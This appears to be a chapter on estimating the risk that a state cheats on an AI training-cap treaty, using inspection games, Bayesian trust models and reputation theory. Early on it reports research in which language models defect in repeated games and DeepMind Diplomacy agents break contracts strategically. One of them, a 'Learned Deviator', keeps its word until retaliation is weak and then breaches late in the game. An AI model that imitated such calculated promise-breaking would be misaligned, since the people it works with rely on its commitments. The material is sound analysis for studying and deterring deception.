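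Some AI models follow the theory more closely than people do. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. A 75% chance caps the effective discount factor at 0.25, below the 0.5 required in the example above. Google's Gemini defected unconditionally at 75%, but OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games, and some cooperated most of the time even in the final round.

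These results suggest that the risk of B cheating on the cap will rise towards the expiry date, though not that B will cheat from the start. An analyst who spreads a 10% risk evenly over ten years probably overestimates the risk in the early years and underestimates it in the last ones. Negotiators can reduce the risk by agreeing on a successor treaty well before the current one expires, so that B still has something to lose.

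### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) tested how retaliation and the approaching end of a game affect cheating among AI agents. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate before each move, but nothing binds them to what they agree. Pairs of agents, built at DeepMind, could make contracts about the next turn. Depending on the rules, a contract was either a promise of peace or an agreement on the exact moves both sides would make. Agents that made contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

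The researchers then added agents that broke contracts. One kind assumed its partner would honor the contract, simulated the next turn, and chose the move that did best against that partner, whether or not the contract allowed it. It won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

To counter this, the researchers built a "Sanctioning Agent" that responded to a broken contract by spending the rest of the game trying to lower the offending partner's chance of winning as well as raise its own. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, contract-breakers won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. A milder agent that only stopped negotiating with contract-breakers also reduced their advantage, but by less.

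The last type of agent, the "Learned Deviator", kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. Both thresholds were tuned for play against six Sanctioning Agents. Even so, it won only 1.7% more often than they did under the peace contracts and 1.0% more often under the exact ones. It honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its exact ones.

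The risk of 0.2% or 0.3% per contract is an average, and breaches were concentrated late in the game. Under the peace contracts, the agent broke its word on average at turn 82, in games that lasted 101 turns, and under the exact contracts at turn 93 of 110. A partner had almost nothing to fear in the opening but a great deal to fear near the end if it was too weak to retaliate. The agent won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but that figure doesn't measure what the breach was worth, because the agent chose moments when it was already in a strong position.

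Kramár and colleagues found that the population of Sanctioning Agents was not quite stable, because punishing others also hurts the punisher, and an agent that learns might stop doing it. A might likewise not carry out its threat never to comply again, since that would hurt A as well as B. If B doesn't believe the threat, the compliance condition overstates how much B stands to lose.

### The inspection game

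In Diplomacy, everyone can see a broken contract on the next turn. But a state usually has to pay for inspections to find a secret training run, and it would rather not pay if the other side is complying. The inspection game models this conflict. In the version below, each cell gives the payoff to B, the inspected party, followed by the payoff to A, the inspector. A loses 1 if it inspects, whether or not it catches a breach, and 10 if it misses a breach.

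| | A inspects | A doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **B complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **B cheats** | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If A always inspects, B complies. But then A would save money by not inspecting, which would lead B to cheat, which would lead A to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random with specific probabilities.

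Each side's probability must leave the other indifferent between its options. If B cheats with probability s, A loses 1 by inspecting and 10s on average by not inspecting. These are equal when s = 0.1. If A inspects with probability c, B gets −4c + (1 − c) on average by cheating and 0 by complying. These are equal when c = 0.2. So B cheats in 10% of periods and A inspects in 20%. A catches a breach in 2% of periods, so a record of caught breaches would include a fifth of all breaches.

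Now suppose the penalty for a caught breach rises from 4 to 9. B's probability of cheating stays at 10%, because it depends only on A's costs. A's probability of inspecting falls from 20% to 10%, because with a harsher penalty, fewer inspections leave B indifferent between cheating and complying. To reduce cheating in this model, A would have to make inspecting more attractive to itself. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, B would cheat 5% of the time.

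Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to criticise the usual economic approach to crime, in which a higher penalty leads to fewer offences. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas, but the police patrol less when people obey the law, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating it as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. He showed that rewards for obeying the law have no effect on the equilibrium rate of violation either.

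The prediction that a harsher penalty won't reduce cheating seems too strong when applied to people. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it with 196 subjects, who played 30 rounds in groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and lost either 6 or 25 if caught. In equilibrium, raising the penalty should have left thefts at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. The higher penalty reduced both, and its effect on theft was stronger. They concluded that punishment works because people don't reason as strategically as the theory requires.

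A small change in the payoffs can also make the theory predict that a higher penalty deters cheating. If A collects the penalty as a fine, a higher penalty gives it more reason to inspect, and in the example B's cheating falls from 7% to 5% as the fine rises from 4 to 9. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines deter violations, and their experiment confirmed the prediction. Before A lowers its estimate because of a tougher penalty, it should therefore check whether its inspectors will still have a reason to inspect.

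### Committing to inspections in advance

The 10% also depends on both sides choosing in secret. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce its probability of inspecting in advance. The other party can't announce its own strategy in this way, because it would be openly threatening to break its promise to comply.

If A commits to inspecting 21% of the time, B gets 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 on average by cheating, so B complies. The probability of cheating falls from 10% to zero with only slightly more inspections. A's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21 because it no longer misses any breaches. A higher penalty now also helps. With a penalty of 9, an announced inspection rate just above 10% is enough to deter B.

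*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general version of the argument, proving that the inspector can announce the same rate it would have used in secret. At exactly 20%, B is indifferent between complying and cheating, but A could always make B prefer to comply by inspecting slightly more often. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of the field, describes this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces its rate first, as a natural fit for inspection problems. It is also consistent with the observation in the textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

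A has to keep inspecting a party that it expects to comply, even though each inspection then looks like a waste of money. A government under pressure to save may quietly skip some. If B suspects this, the game returns to the version with 10% cheating. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel" to decide whether to inspect, with a probability that others can verify. A treaty could similarly use a public lottery for site visits, run by a separately funded inspectorate.

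Treaties often allow only a fixed number of inspections. In von Stengel's analysis of this case, the inspected party keeps count, complies while any inspections remain, and cheats once they have run out. Suppose A can inspect B once in two years, and B gains 1 from a successful breach and loses 4 if A catches it. By von Stengel's formula, A should inspect in the first year with a probability of only 1/6, and otherwise save the inspection as a threat. If A inspects in the first year, B will cheat in the second, so the chance of a breach over the two years is 1/6, or about 17%. An analyst should raise the estimated probability of cheating as soon as the last inspection has been used.

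### Where reasoning from payoffs fails

All these results depend on knowing the payoffs, and for the training cap even their ranking is disputed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an AI agreement depends on how much the first state to defect would increase its chance of winning the race. If states believed that a defector could do something decisive before others could respond, an agreement that relied on verification alone would become unstable. With near-real-time monitoring, though, a defector might have only hours before others responded.

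*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead treats the race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. It concludes that rational states would be unlikely to need enforcement. In the notation used here, R is then greater than T, so the compliance condition holds for any discount factor and any detection probability. B might still cheat out of fear that A will. For example, if R is 5, T is 3, P is 1 and the payoff for complying alone is 0, B does better by complying only if it thinks the chance that A will comply is more than one-third. Reassuring B would then be the best way to lower the risk of cheating, and threats could raise it.

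An analyst who can't tell whether B is playing a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can take a weighted average of the probabilities for the two games, as with the reference classes. If A detects a quarter of breaches, the probability that an opportunist cheats is 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and close to zero in the trust dilemma, provided B trusts A. Weighting the two games equally gives a probability of about 25%.

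Domestic politics is another problem, because states don't make decisions as single players. Suppose B's leader would have a discount factor of 0.95 in a secure job, but has a 40% chance of losing office each year and cares only about what happens while in office. The leader's effective discount factor is then 0.57, which is too low for compliance if A detects half of all breaches, even if a breach would badly hurt the country as a whole. Similarly, a ministry that wants a secret run may get the benefits while others bear the harm. A successor may also have different aims, which fits the earlier finding that alliance violations are more likely after a change in how a state makes policy. A should therefore ask who would order the breach and what that person would gain and lose.

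Finally, monitors make mistakes. Suppose they detect a breach with probability 0.5 but also raise a false alarm in 10% of years when B complies, and that A permanently ends cooperation after any alarm. Compliance is now worth less to B, because A may end cooperation even if B complies. The required discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.77, and the probability that an opportunist cheats rises from 17% to 42%. Even if B never cheated, the agreement would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten years.

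Both sides want to avoid false alarms, so an inspector can reasonably announce its procedures in advance. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies this case and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies. But the announced procedure has to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missed breaches. Suppose A uses two independent monitors with the error rates above and retaliates only if both raise an alarm in the same year. An honest partnership would then have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, but A would catch only a quarter of breaches, and the probability that an opportunist cheats would rise from 42% to 53%.

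## Learning from the counterparty's own record

If A has dealt with B before, it can use B's record as well as payoffs to estimate the chance of cheating. Suppose that, alongside the training cap, each state has promised to declare all its new data centres at the end of every quarter. After five years B has made 20 declarations, and A has found nothing missing from any of them. A wants to know how likely B is to leave something out of the next one.

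### Counting kept and broken promises

The usual method treats every promise as either kept or broken and assumes B breaks each with the same unknown probability, θ. A describes its uncertainty about θ with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The curve's height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and the distribution's mean is a/(a + b).

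This curve makes Bayes' rule easy to apply. If B breaks k promises and keeps m, the probability of that record is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^m. Multiplying this by the prior curve adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + m in place of b. A can therefore treat these parameters as counts of broken and kept promises, including some imaginary ones that represent its initial beliefs. A yes-or-no outcome like this is called a Bernoulli trial, and the method is called the beta-Bernoulli model. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied it to online trade.

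Suppose that states in B's position have broken about 20% of such promises, and that A gives this figure the weight of ten observations. A then starts with 2 broken promises and 8 kept ones. B's 20 declarations raise the second count to 28, so the mean is 2/30, or 6.7%, which is also the probability that B will break its next promise. If A had started with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely (a = b = 1), the answer would be 1/22, or 4.5%.

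The weight of the prior matters as much as its mean:

| Prior | After 20 kept | After 19 kept, 1 broken | After 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (50%, worth 2 observations) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 20%, worth 2 observations | 1.8% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 20%, worth 10 observations | 6.7% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 20%, worth 50 observations | 14% | 16% | 6.7% |

The weight A gives the prior should depend on how much the states in the reference class differ from one another. If nearly all of them break about a fifth of their promises, B probably does too, and A should give the prior the weight of 50 observations or more. If most never break a promise but a few break them constantly, B's own record should soon outweigh the prior.

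A should also keep the counts, not only the percentage. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust as an agent's expectation that another will keep a promise, and point out that a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An estimate of 6.7% could come from 2 broken promises in 30 or from 200 in 3,000. One more breach would raise the first estimate to 9.7% and leave the second at 6.7%.

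A also needs the counts to predict more than one promise ahead. If A knew that θ was exactly 6.7%, the chance of at least one breach in the next ten promises would be 50%. Under the beta distribution with counts of 2 and 28, it is 45%, because each further kept promise would be a sign that θ is low. This gap grows when the counts are smaller.

Two outcomes may be too few, since a declaration might be late or incomplete without being a deliberate breach. In his survey, Liu describes the Dirichlet model, which extends the beta model by keeping a separate count for each kind of outcome. Each new observation is still added to the matching count.

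### How little a clean record proves

A state that breaks 14% of its promises will still keep 20 in a row about 5% of the time. After 20 kept promises, 14% is therefore the 95% upper bound on a state's breach rate, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^20 = 0.05.

The bound after n clean trials can be approximated as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who read of an operation with no recorded complications. They state it for more than 30 patients. At 20 it gives 15%, which is slightly too high. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, A would need to see B keep about 300 promises,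 which would take 75 years at B's rate of four a year.

Using the upper bound as the estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a third state has broken 12 of its last 100 promises. With the same prior as before, A's estimate for that state is 14/110, or about 13%. If A compares this with the 15% bound for B, the state with twelve known breaches looks like the safer partner. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such figures. If A had three partners with records like B's, the 15% figures would imply a 39% chance that at least one breaks its next promise, while the 6.7% estimates would imply 19%.

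A uniform prior is not neutral, because other priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, sets a and b to one half and gives 2.4% after 20 kept promises, about half the uniform prior's 4.5%. Setting both to zero gives 0%, which no sensible government would believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends putting what one knows into the prior and using the whole posterior distribution, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For A, that means openly defending the 20% and the weight of ten observations, so that anyone who disagrees can dispute those two numbers.

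Most records are much shorter than B's. Liu cites a study by Resnick and Zeckhauser of five months of trade on eBay, in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once and 98.9% traded fewer than four times. One kept promise would lower A's estimate from 20% to 18%. With a record this short, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, or on adding what other people have seen.

### Letting old conduct fade

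In the beta model θ never changes, which is why ElSalamouny (2009) calls it a static model. But B's government may have changed since the first declarations, and A might reasonably care more about last year's conduct than about conduct five years ago.

One remedy is to give each older promise less weight. If the latest counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81 and so on, B's 20 kept promises add up to

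(1 − 0.9^20)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.8

effective observations. A's estimate becomes 2/(10 + 8.8), or 10.6%, instead of 6.7%. The timing of a breach now matters too. If B had broken one promise out of the 20, the estimate would be 16% if it was the latest and 11% if it was the first.

The drawback is that good conduct can lower A's estimate only so far. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless clean record counts as only 10 observations, so the estimate can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. With a factor of 0.98, the record can count as up to 50 observations, and the minimum is 3.3%. A should set the factor by how quickly it thinks B's conduct could change. At 0.9 per quarter, a promise loses half its weight in about 20 months, which is fast for a stable bureaucracy and perhaps slow for a start-up. If A knows of a particular break, such as a coup, it makes more sense to discount everything before it at once.

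Many systems use a simpler version, which *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) calls "controlled forgetting". The agent stores a single running average. At each step, it multiplies the old average by, say, 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new observation (1 for a breach, 0 for a kept promise). Burgess recommends this for simple software agents because it needs far less memory than storing the last N results. But if the average starts at 20%, 20 kept promises in a row bring it down to 0.2 × 0.9^20, or 2.4%.

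That is less than a quarter of the 10.6% above, from the same record and the same factor. The running average discounts the prior along with B's old conduct, leaving only 12% of the prior's weight after 20 steps. An estimator who discounted old evidence out of caution would end up more confident than one who discounted nothing. The prior comes from the conduct of many other states and doesn't become less relevant when B files another declaration, so A should discount only B's record.

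Liu also describes models in which trust drifts over time. One family, used for sensor networks, multiplies the previous level of trust by a factor such as 0.85 before taking in each new observation, and allows for some random movement. Trust in a sensor then tends to decline unless new evidence renews it. This suits a device that wears out but is harder to justify for a state, which could just as easily become more reliable.

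### When an accident looks like a breach

Suppose A finds a data centre missing from B's twenty-first declaration. B may have hidden it, or a clerk may have lost a form. Counting the omission as a broken promise would raise the estimate from 6.7% to 9.7% (3/31).

If A thinks that accidents cause omissions in 3% of the declarations that B intends to be complete, it can refine its estimate. Before this declaration, A expected a deliberate omission with probability 6.7% and an accidental one with probability 0.933 × 3%, or 2.8%. The chance that this omission was deliberate is 6.7/9.5, or about 70%. A can add 0.7 to the count of broken promises and 0.3 to the count of kept ones, which gives a new estimate of 2.7/31, or 8.7%.

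Accidents matter even more in the model with two types. A reliable type never cheats, so if accidents were impossible, one breach would prove that B was an opportunist. Bergstra and Burgess give the name "damnation" to the policy of writing off a party after a single broken promise, and call it excessive because the cause may be beyond the party's control. Suppose an opportunist omits something deliberately 40% of the time, and both types make accidental omissions at the 3% rate. An omission is then about 14 times as likely from an opportunist as from a reliable state. If A started with a 25% credence that B was an opportunist, that credence rises to 82%, which leaves room for B to explain. (The grim trigger described earlier also treats a single breach as final, but it is a threat about what A will do, and A can make it without believing that B will always cheat.)

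A can also make the opposite mistake of counting a broken promise as kept. If A would notice only half of all omissions, each apparently complete quarterly declaration should count as roughly half a kept promise, and the estimate after 20 of them is about 10%, not 6.7%.

The parties may disagree about what happened. In Burgess's account, each observer, including the party that made the promise, judges from its own information whether the promise was kept. B may sincerely believe that a declaration is complete when A considers it false. A's record of B therefore partly reflects how A reads the treaty, which is another reason to settle the definition of a breach first.

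### Inferring what the other side wants

Counts leave out the circumstances of each act. If B stopped declaring its data centres just after A had failed to declare its own, the counts would be the same as if B had stopped unprovoked. A needs a model of B's aims to tell these cases apart.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that works in this way, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It holds credences about each other player's utility function, the rule by which that player values outcomes. In the basic version there are three possibilities. A selfish player values only its own payoff, an altruistic player values everyone's payoff as much as its own, and a reciprocator values another player's payoff in proportion to its credence that the other is a reciprocator too. In symbols, agent i chooses the action that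 maximises

own payoff + Σ (payoff of j × i's credence that j is a reciprocator)

where the sum runs over the other players. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that a stranger is a reciprocator and splits the rest equally between the other types.

In the simplest game, a player can either give up 1 so that the other player gets 3, or do nothing. A reciprocator gives whenever it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other player is also a reciprocator, because 3 times that chance is then more than the 1 it gives up. It therefore gives to strangers, since it assigns them a 0.5 chance of being reciprocators.

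Suppose A is a reciprocator, B moves first, and 5% of moves are accidents in which a player does the opposite of what it intended. If B gives nothing, A's credence that B is selfish rises from 25% to 86%, because both of the other types would have given. A's credence that B is a reciprocator falls to 9%, so A gives nothing in return. But if A had moved first and given nothing, a reciprocator would have had good reason to withhold. B's refusal would then raise A's credence that B is selfish only to 33%, and its credence that B is a reciprocator would rise to 66%.

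This reasoning requires A to know what B believed about A, which depends on what B thought A believed about B, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by having each agent keep track of what both have seen. A then assumes that B believes about A what an outsider would believe after watching the same events.

The agent can forgive without a separate rule because it applies Bayes' rule and knows how often accidents happen. If B had given three times before its first refusal, A's credence that B is selfish would be only about 0.1%, and A would attribute the refusal to an accident. A refusal in the first interaction does far more damage than a later one, since A stops giving at once and B may then see A as selfish.

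The researchers tested the agent in simulated evolution, where types of player that earn more become more common. In one set of tests, each decision had randomly drawn costs, benefits and options, so no strategy could rely on recognising a familiar game. With accidents in 2.5% of moves, selfish players dominated when pairs met only once or twice, but Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at any accident rate below 30%. The reciprocators usually identified a selfish partner within a few moves, but took longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator, because both start by giving.

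Another set of tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with opponents that included unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat players (which copy the other's last move), several more forgiving strategies, and strategies designed to extort. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common player under nearly all the conditions tested, though unconditional defectors still won when the games were very short or the gains from cooperation very small. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down once accidents exceeded 10% of moves, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still came out ahead at accident rates of 20–30%.

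It worked much less well when players misperceived each other's actions. When players met only once but could all watch each other, cooperation survived accident rates above 20%, but selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. Everyone sees an accident, so their beliefs still agree. After a misperception, two players hold different beliefs, and each assumes that the other saw the same thing. A and B could easily be in this position, since each has its own satellites and analysts.

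These results support reasoning about aims, but they come from conditions that favoured it. The agent knew the payoffs and the accident rate, and its prior included every type of player in the tournament. A government has to guess all of these. If B is a type A never considered, such as a state whose army hides data centres from its own foreign ministry, A will settle on whichever type it did consider that fits best, and may become very confident in it.

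### When the next promise is different

All of these methods assume that past and future promises are alike. Bergstra and Burgess say that prediction from past evidence assumes the world is "basically constant", and Burgess warns that the past may not be a reliable guide even when a process looks steady. Forgetting older evidence helps when B changes gradually, but not when the next promise is of a different kind.

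Bergstra and Burgess accordingly judge trust separately for each type of promise. B's 20 declarations are evidence about declarations, but A is mainly concerned about the cap. When there is no direct evidence, Bergstra and Burgess allow an agent to start from the other party's record on other kinds of promises, though they admit that it is easy to question whether this is rational. A could do this by counting each kept declaration as a fraction of a kept promise about the cap. If A uses the same prior for the cap and a fraction of one quarter, the 20 declarations count as 5 observations, and the estimate is 2/15, or 13%, compared with 6.7% at full weight. A has to choose the fraction by judgment, considering whether the same officials are responsible for both promises and whether the temptations are similar.

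The size of the temptation matters most. Suppose A starts with a 25% credence that B is an opportunist. If an opportunist would keep 95% of easy promises, then 20 kept ones lower that credence to 11%. If an opportunist would keep only 70% of hard promises, five kept ones lower it to 5%. The five hard promises are better evidence than the 20 easy ones, although the beta model gives them only a quarter of the weight. A promise to declare a data centre that satellites can photograph anyway is easy to keep, and so is a cap that doesn't yet bind. An opportunist may keep such promises to be trusted with a bigger one.

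## When good behaviour is a strategy

Suppose A starts with a 20% credence that B is an opportunist, and B then keeps 20 small promises in a row. If an opportunist would break each promise with a probability of 10%, it would have a 12% chance of keeping all of them (0.9^20), and A's credence falls to 3%. But if an opportunist would keep every promise while the stakes are low, both types produce the same record (game theorists say that they "pool"). The likelihood ratio is then 1, and A's credence stays at 20%. A can't tell from the record which calculation applies.

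A could allow for both possibilities. Suppose that of 100 states like B, 80 are reliable, 10 are careless opportunists that break a tenth of their promises, and 10 are patient opportunists that keep all their small promises. After 20 promises, the reliable states, the patient opportunists and about one of the careless ones would still have a clean record. A's credence that B is an opportunist is then 12%, and it can't fall below 11% however long the record gets. A long record helps A rule out careless opportunists but not patient ones, which are the most likely to be planning a larger breach.

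The beta model misses this, so its estimate keeps falling as long as the record stays clean.

### Why an opportunist imitates a reliable type

Three papers from 1982 explain when imitation is worthwhile. Two of them start from a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. When a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which costs both of them money. The store has no reason to fight the last competitor, since there is nobody left to scare off, so by backward induction it has no reason to fight any of them, even though fighting the first few to deter the rest seems sensible. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in a report version of *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the puzzle to the assumption that competitors know the store's motives for certain. If they do, the store's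 past conduct is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior".

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assumed that competitors see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A weak store then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market once would prove it weak, and later competitors would then enter. Suppose a competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. If competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store is strong, nobody enters until only three towns are left. With more than ten towns to go, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep competitors out.

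The same reasoning applies to a treaty with a known expiry date. Suppose A sees any breach at once and then leaves for good, and that each year A stays only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. An opportunist gains by cheating in any given year, but would rather comply than have no treaty.

In the last year an opportunist cheats, so A stays only if its credence that B is reliable is at least 50%. In the year before, if A's credence is above 50%, an opportunist complies, because A will then stay for the last year and the opportunist can cheat then. If A's credence is only 25%, an opportunist complies with a probability of one-third in equilibrium. If opportunists always complied, A would learn nothing from compliance and would leave before the last year, so complying would be pointless. If they always cheated, compliance would prove that B was reliable, so every opportunist would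 want to comply. With a probability of one-third, the total chance of compliance is 25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%, which is just enough for A to stay. If B complies, A's credence rises to 25%/50%, or 50%, for the final year.

Each extra year left halves the credence A needs to stay. In general, if A needs a probability of compliance of at least τ, then with n years left it will stay as long as its credence that B is reliable is at least τ^n.

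| Years left, including this one | Credence A needs if τ is 50% | Credence A needs if τ is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% |

The right-hand column matters more for arms treaties, where a single breach can do great harm. A tiny prior can sustain good conduct over ten years only if A will accept an even chance of being cheated.

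If A is 80% confident that B is reliable and τ is 50%, an opportunist complies for nine years and cheats in the tenth. A's estimate of the chance of a breach should therefore be 0% in each of the first nine years and 20% in the last. The beta model, starting at 20% with the weight of ten observations, would instead have fallen to 10.5% by the tenth year. If τ is 90%, an opportunist may cheat as early as the eighth year. The risk is then zero for seven years, 1% in the eighth, and 10% in each of the last two if A is still in the treaty.

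Some opportunists won't bother to imitate. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak store gives in to the first competitor if it is impatient enough. If an unchallenged market is worth twice what a price war costs, this happens when the store's discount factor is below one-third. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a firm values a reputation more, and will pay more to get one, when it is patient and has many future encounters. A clean record is therefore good evidence that B isn't an impatient opportunist, but it does little to rule out a patient one.

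### When both sides can cheat

In the treaty example, A's only choice was whether to stay. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies the case where both sides can cheat. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on this chance and on the payoffs, but not on the length of the game.

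With the payoffs used for the compliance condition (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula gives a limit of 62 rounds. While more than 62 rounds remain, a rational player always imitates tit-for-tat, and its partner "infers nothing" from its conduct. With one round per quarter, A would learn nothing about B's type until the last fifteen years of a treaty. The limit is loose, as they acknowledge. In one case, where the player is certain to be playing tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defections in the last ten rounds, although one would expect them only in the final round.

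They also show that A doesn't need to have any real doubt about B. Suppose A knows that B is an opportunist, but B isn't sure that A knows. B will still behave well in the hope of deceiving A, and A will act as if deceived, because it benefits too. A third state would therefore be mistaken to take A's good relations with B as evidence that A's officials believe in B's good faith.

Whether cooperation lasts depends on the kind of reliability A has in mind. If B would comply whatever A did, A would have no reason to comply, so a tit-for-tat partner sustains cooperation in this game but an unconditionally honest one doesn't. Kreps and colleagues find that doubt about only one player's per-round payoffs is never enough, and that there must be doubt about both players. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, makes a similar point about the chain store, where a small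 chance that the store always shares its markets changes nothing. An analyst who uses these models should therefore say which type B is supposed to be imitating.

Backward induction can also fail when the number of rounds isn't common knowledge. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible. If neither state is sure what the other believes about the expiry date, an opportunist may behave well even without a reliable type to imitate.

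### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely subjects thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. If people cooperate early only out of habit or kindness, neither change should matter much. According to the abstract, the subjects' responses "strongly support" the model's prediction.

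This is evidence that people build reputations on purpose, though it doesn't show that they calculate as precisely as the model requires. The experiment by Mao and colleagues is consistent with this, since the 40% who kept cooperating gave the other players a reason to cooperate until late in each game. It also suggests that reliable types are much more common among people than the one in a thousand in Kreps and Wilson's example. But governments choose their officials and face much larger temptations, so A can't use a figure from either experiment for B.

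### How often good conduct can surprise an observer

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a limit to how long A can reasonably go on doubting a partner that always complies, even if its good conduct may be an act. The limit holds in every equilibrium, and they found it without having to work out exactly what each type does.

Suppose A gives a 1% credence to B being a committed type, one that complies every year no matter what. Let q be the probability, across all types, that A gives to B complying this year. If B complies, Bayes' rule turns the 1% into 1%/q, because a committed type was certain to comply. If q was below 50%, A's credence in the committed type more than doubles. Compliance can never lower that credence, since q can't be greater than 1. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it above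 100%, so B can comply in at most six of the years when A gives compliance a chance below 50%.

Manea (2016), in the lecture slides *Reputation*, gives the general version. The number of such surprises is at most ln(prior)/ln(q), where q is now the level of confidence that A fails to reach. Here that is ln 0.01/ln 0.5, or 6.6. The limit is much higher if A wants to be surer than 50%:

| Prior credence in the committed type | Times A can be under 50% sure | Under 90% sure | Under 99% sure |
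|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21 | 229 |
| 1% | 6 | 43 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 65 | 687 |

Fudenberg and Levine used this to show that a sufficiently patient player can get almost as much as if it could publicly commit itself to its best course of action. It has to follow that course until the others expect it. So if B's best commitment is to comply, a patient but opportunistic B can earn nearly all the benefits of being known as reliable.

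The limit is on the number of times A can be surprised, not the number of years, and the surprises can come late. A might expect compliance for fifteen years, begin to doubt as the expiry date approaches, and be surprised for the first time when B complies in year sixteen. Wolitzky points out that observers become convinced that the player will behave well, but not necessarily that it is committed to doing so. In the treaty example, A was certain that B would comply in each of the first nine years, even though it still thought there was a 20% chance that B was an opportunist. The limit applies only while B keeps complying, so it doesn't protect A if B stops.

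It also assumes that the relationship continues. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which the players' actions can permanently end the relationship, and notes that play may be expected to end well before the number of surprises reaches Fudenberg and Levine's limit. If A leaves the treaty the first time its confidence falls below 90%, B won't get the chance to surprise A 43 times.

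Fudenberg and Levine's observers each play only once, whereas A will deal with B for years and cares about its own future. According to Wolitzky, the result can then fail even when B is much more patient than A. Suppose A inspects heavily and B complies every year. A may become convinced that B will keep complying under heavy inspection, but it wants to know whether it could safely inspect less. B might be following the rule "comply until the inspectors leave, then cheat", and A can't rule that out however many years B complies, because the inspectors never left. Random variation in what the players observe helps because it sometimes produces the unusual situations that A needs to learn about.

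### Why reputations fade when monitoring is imperfect

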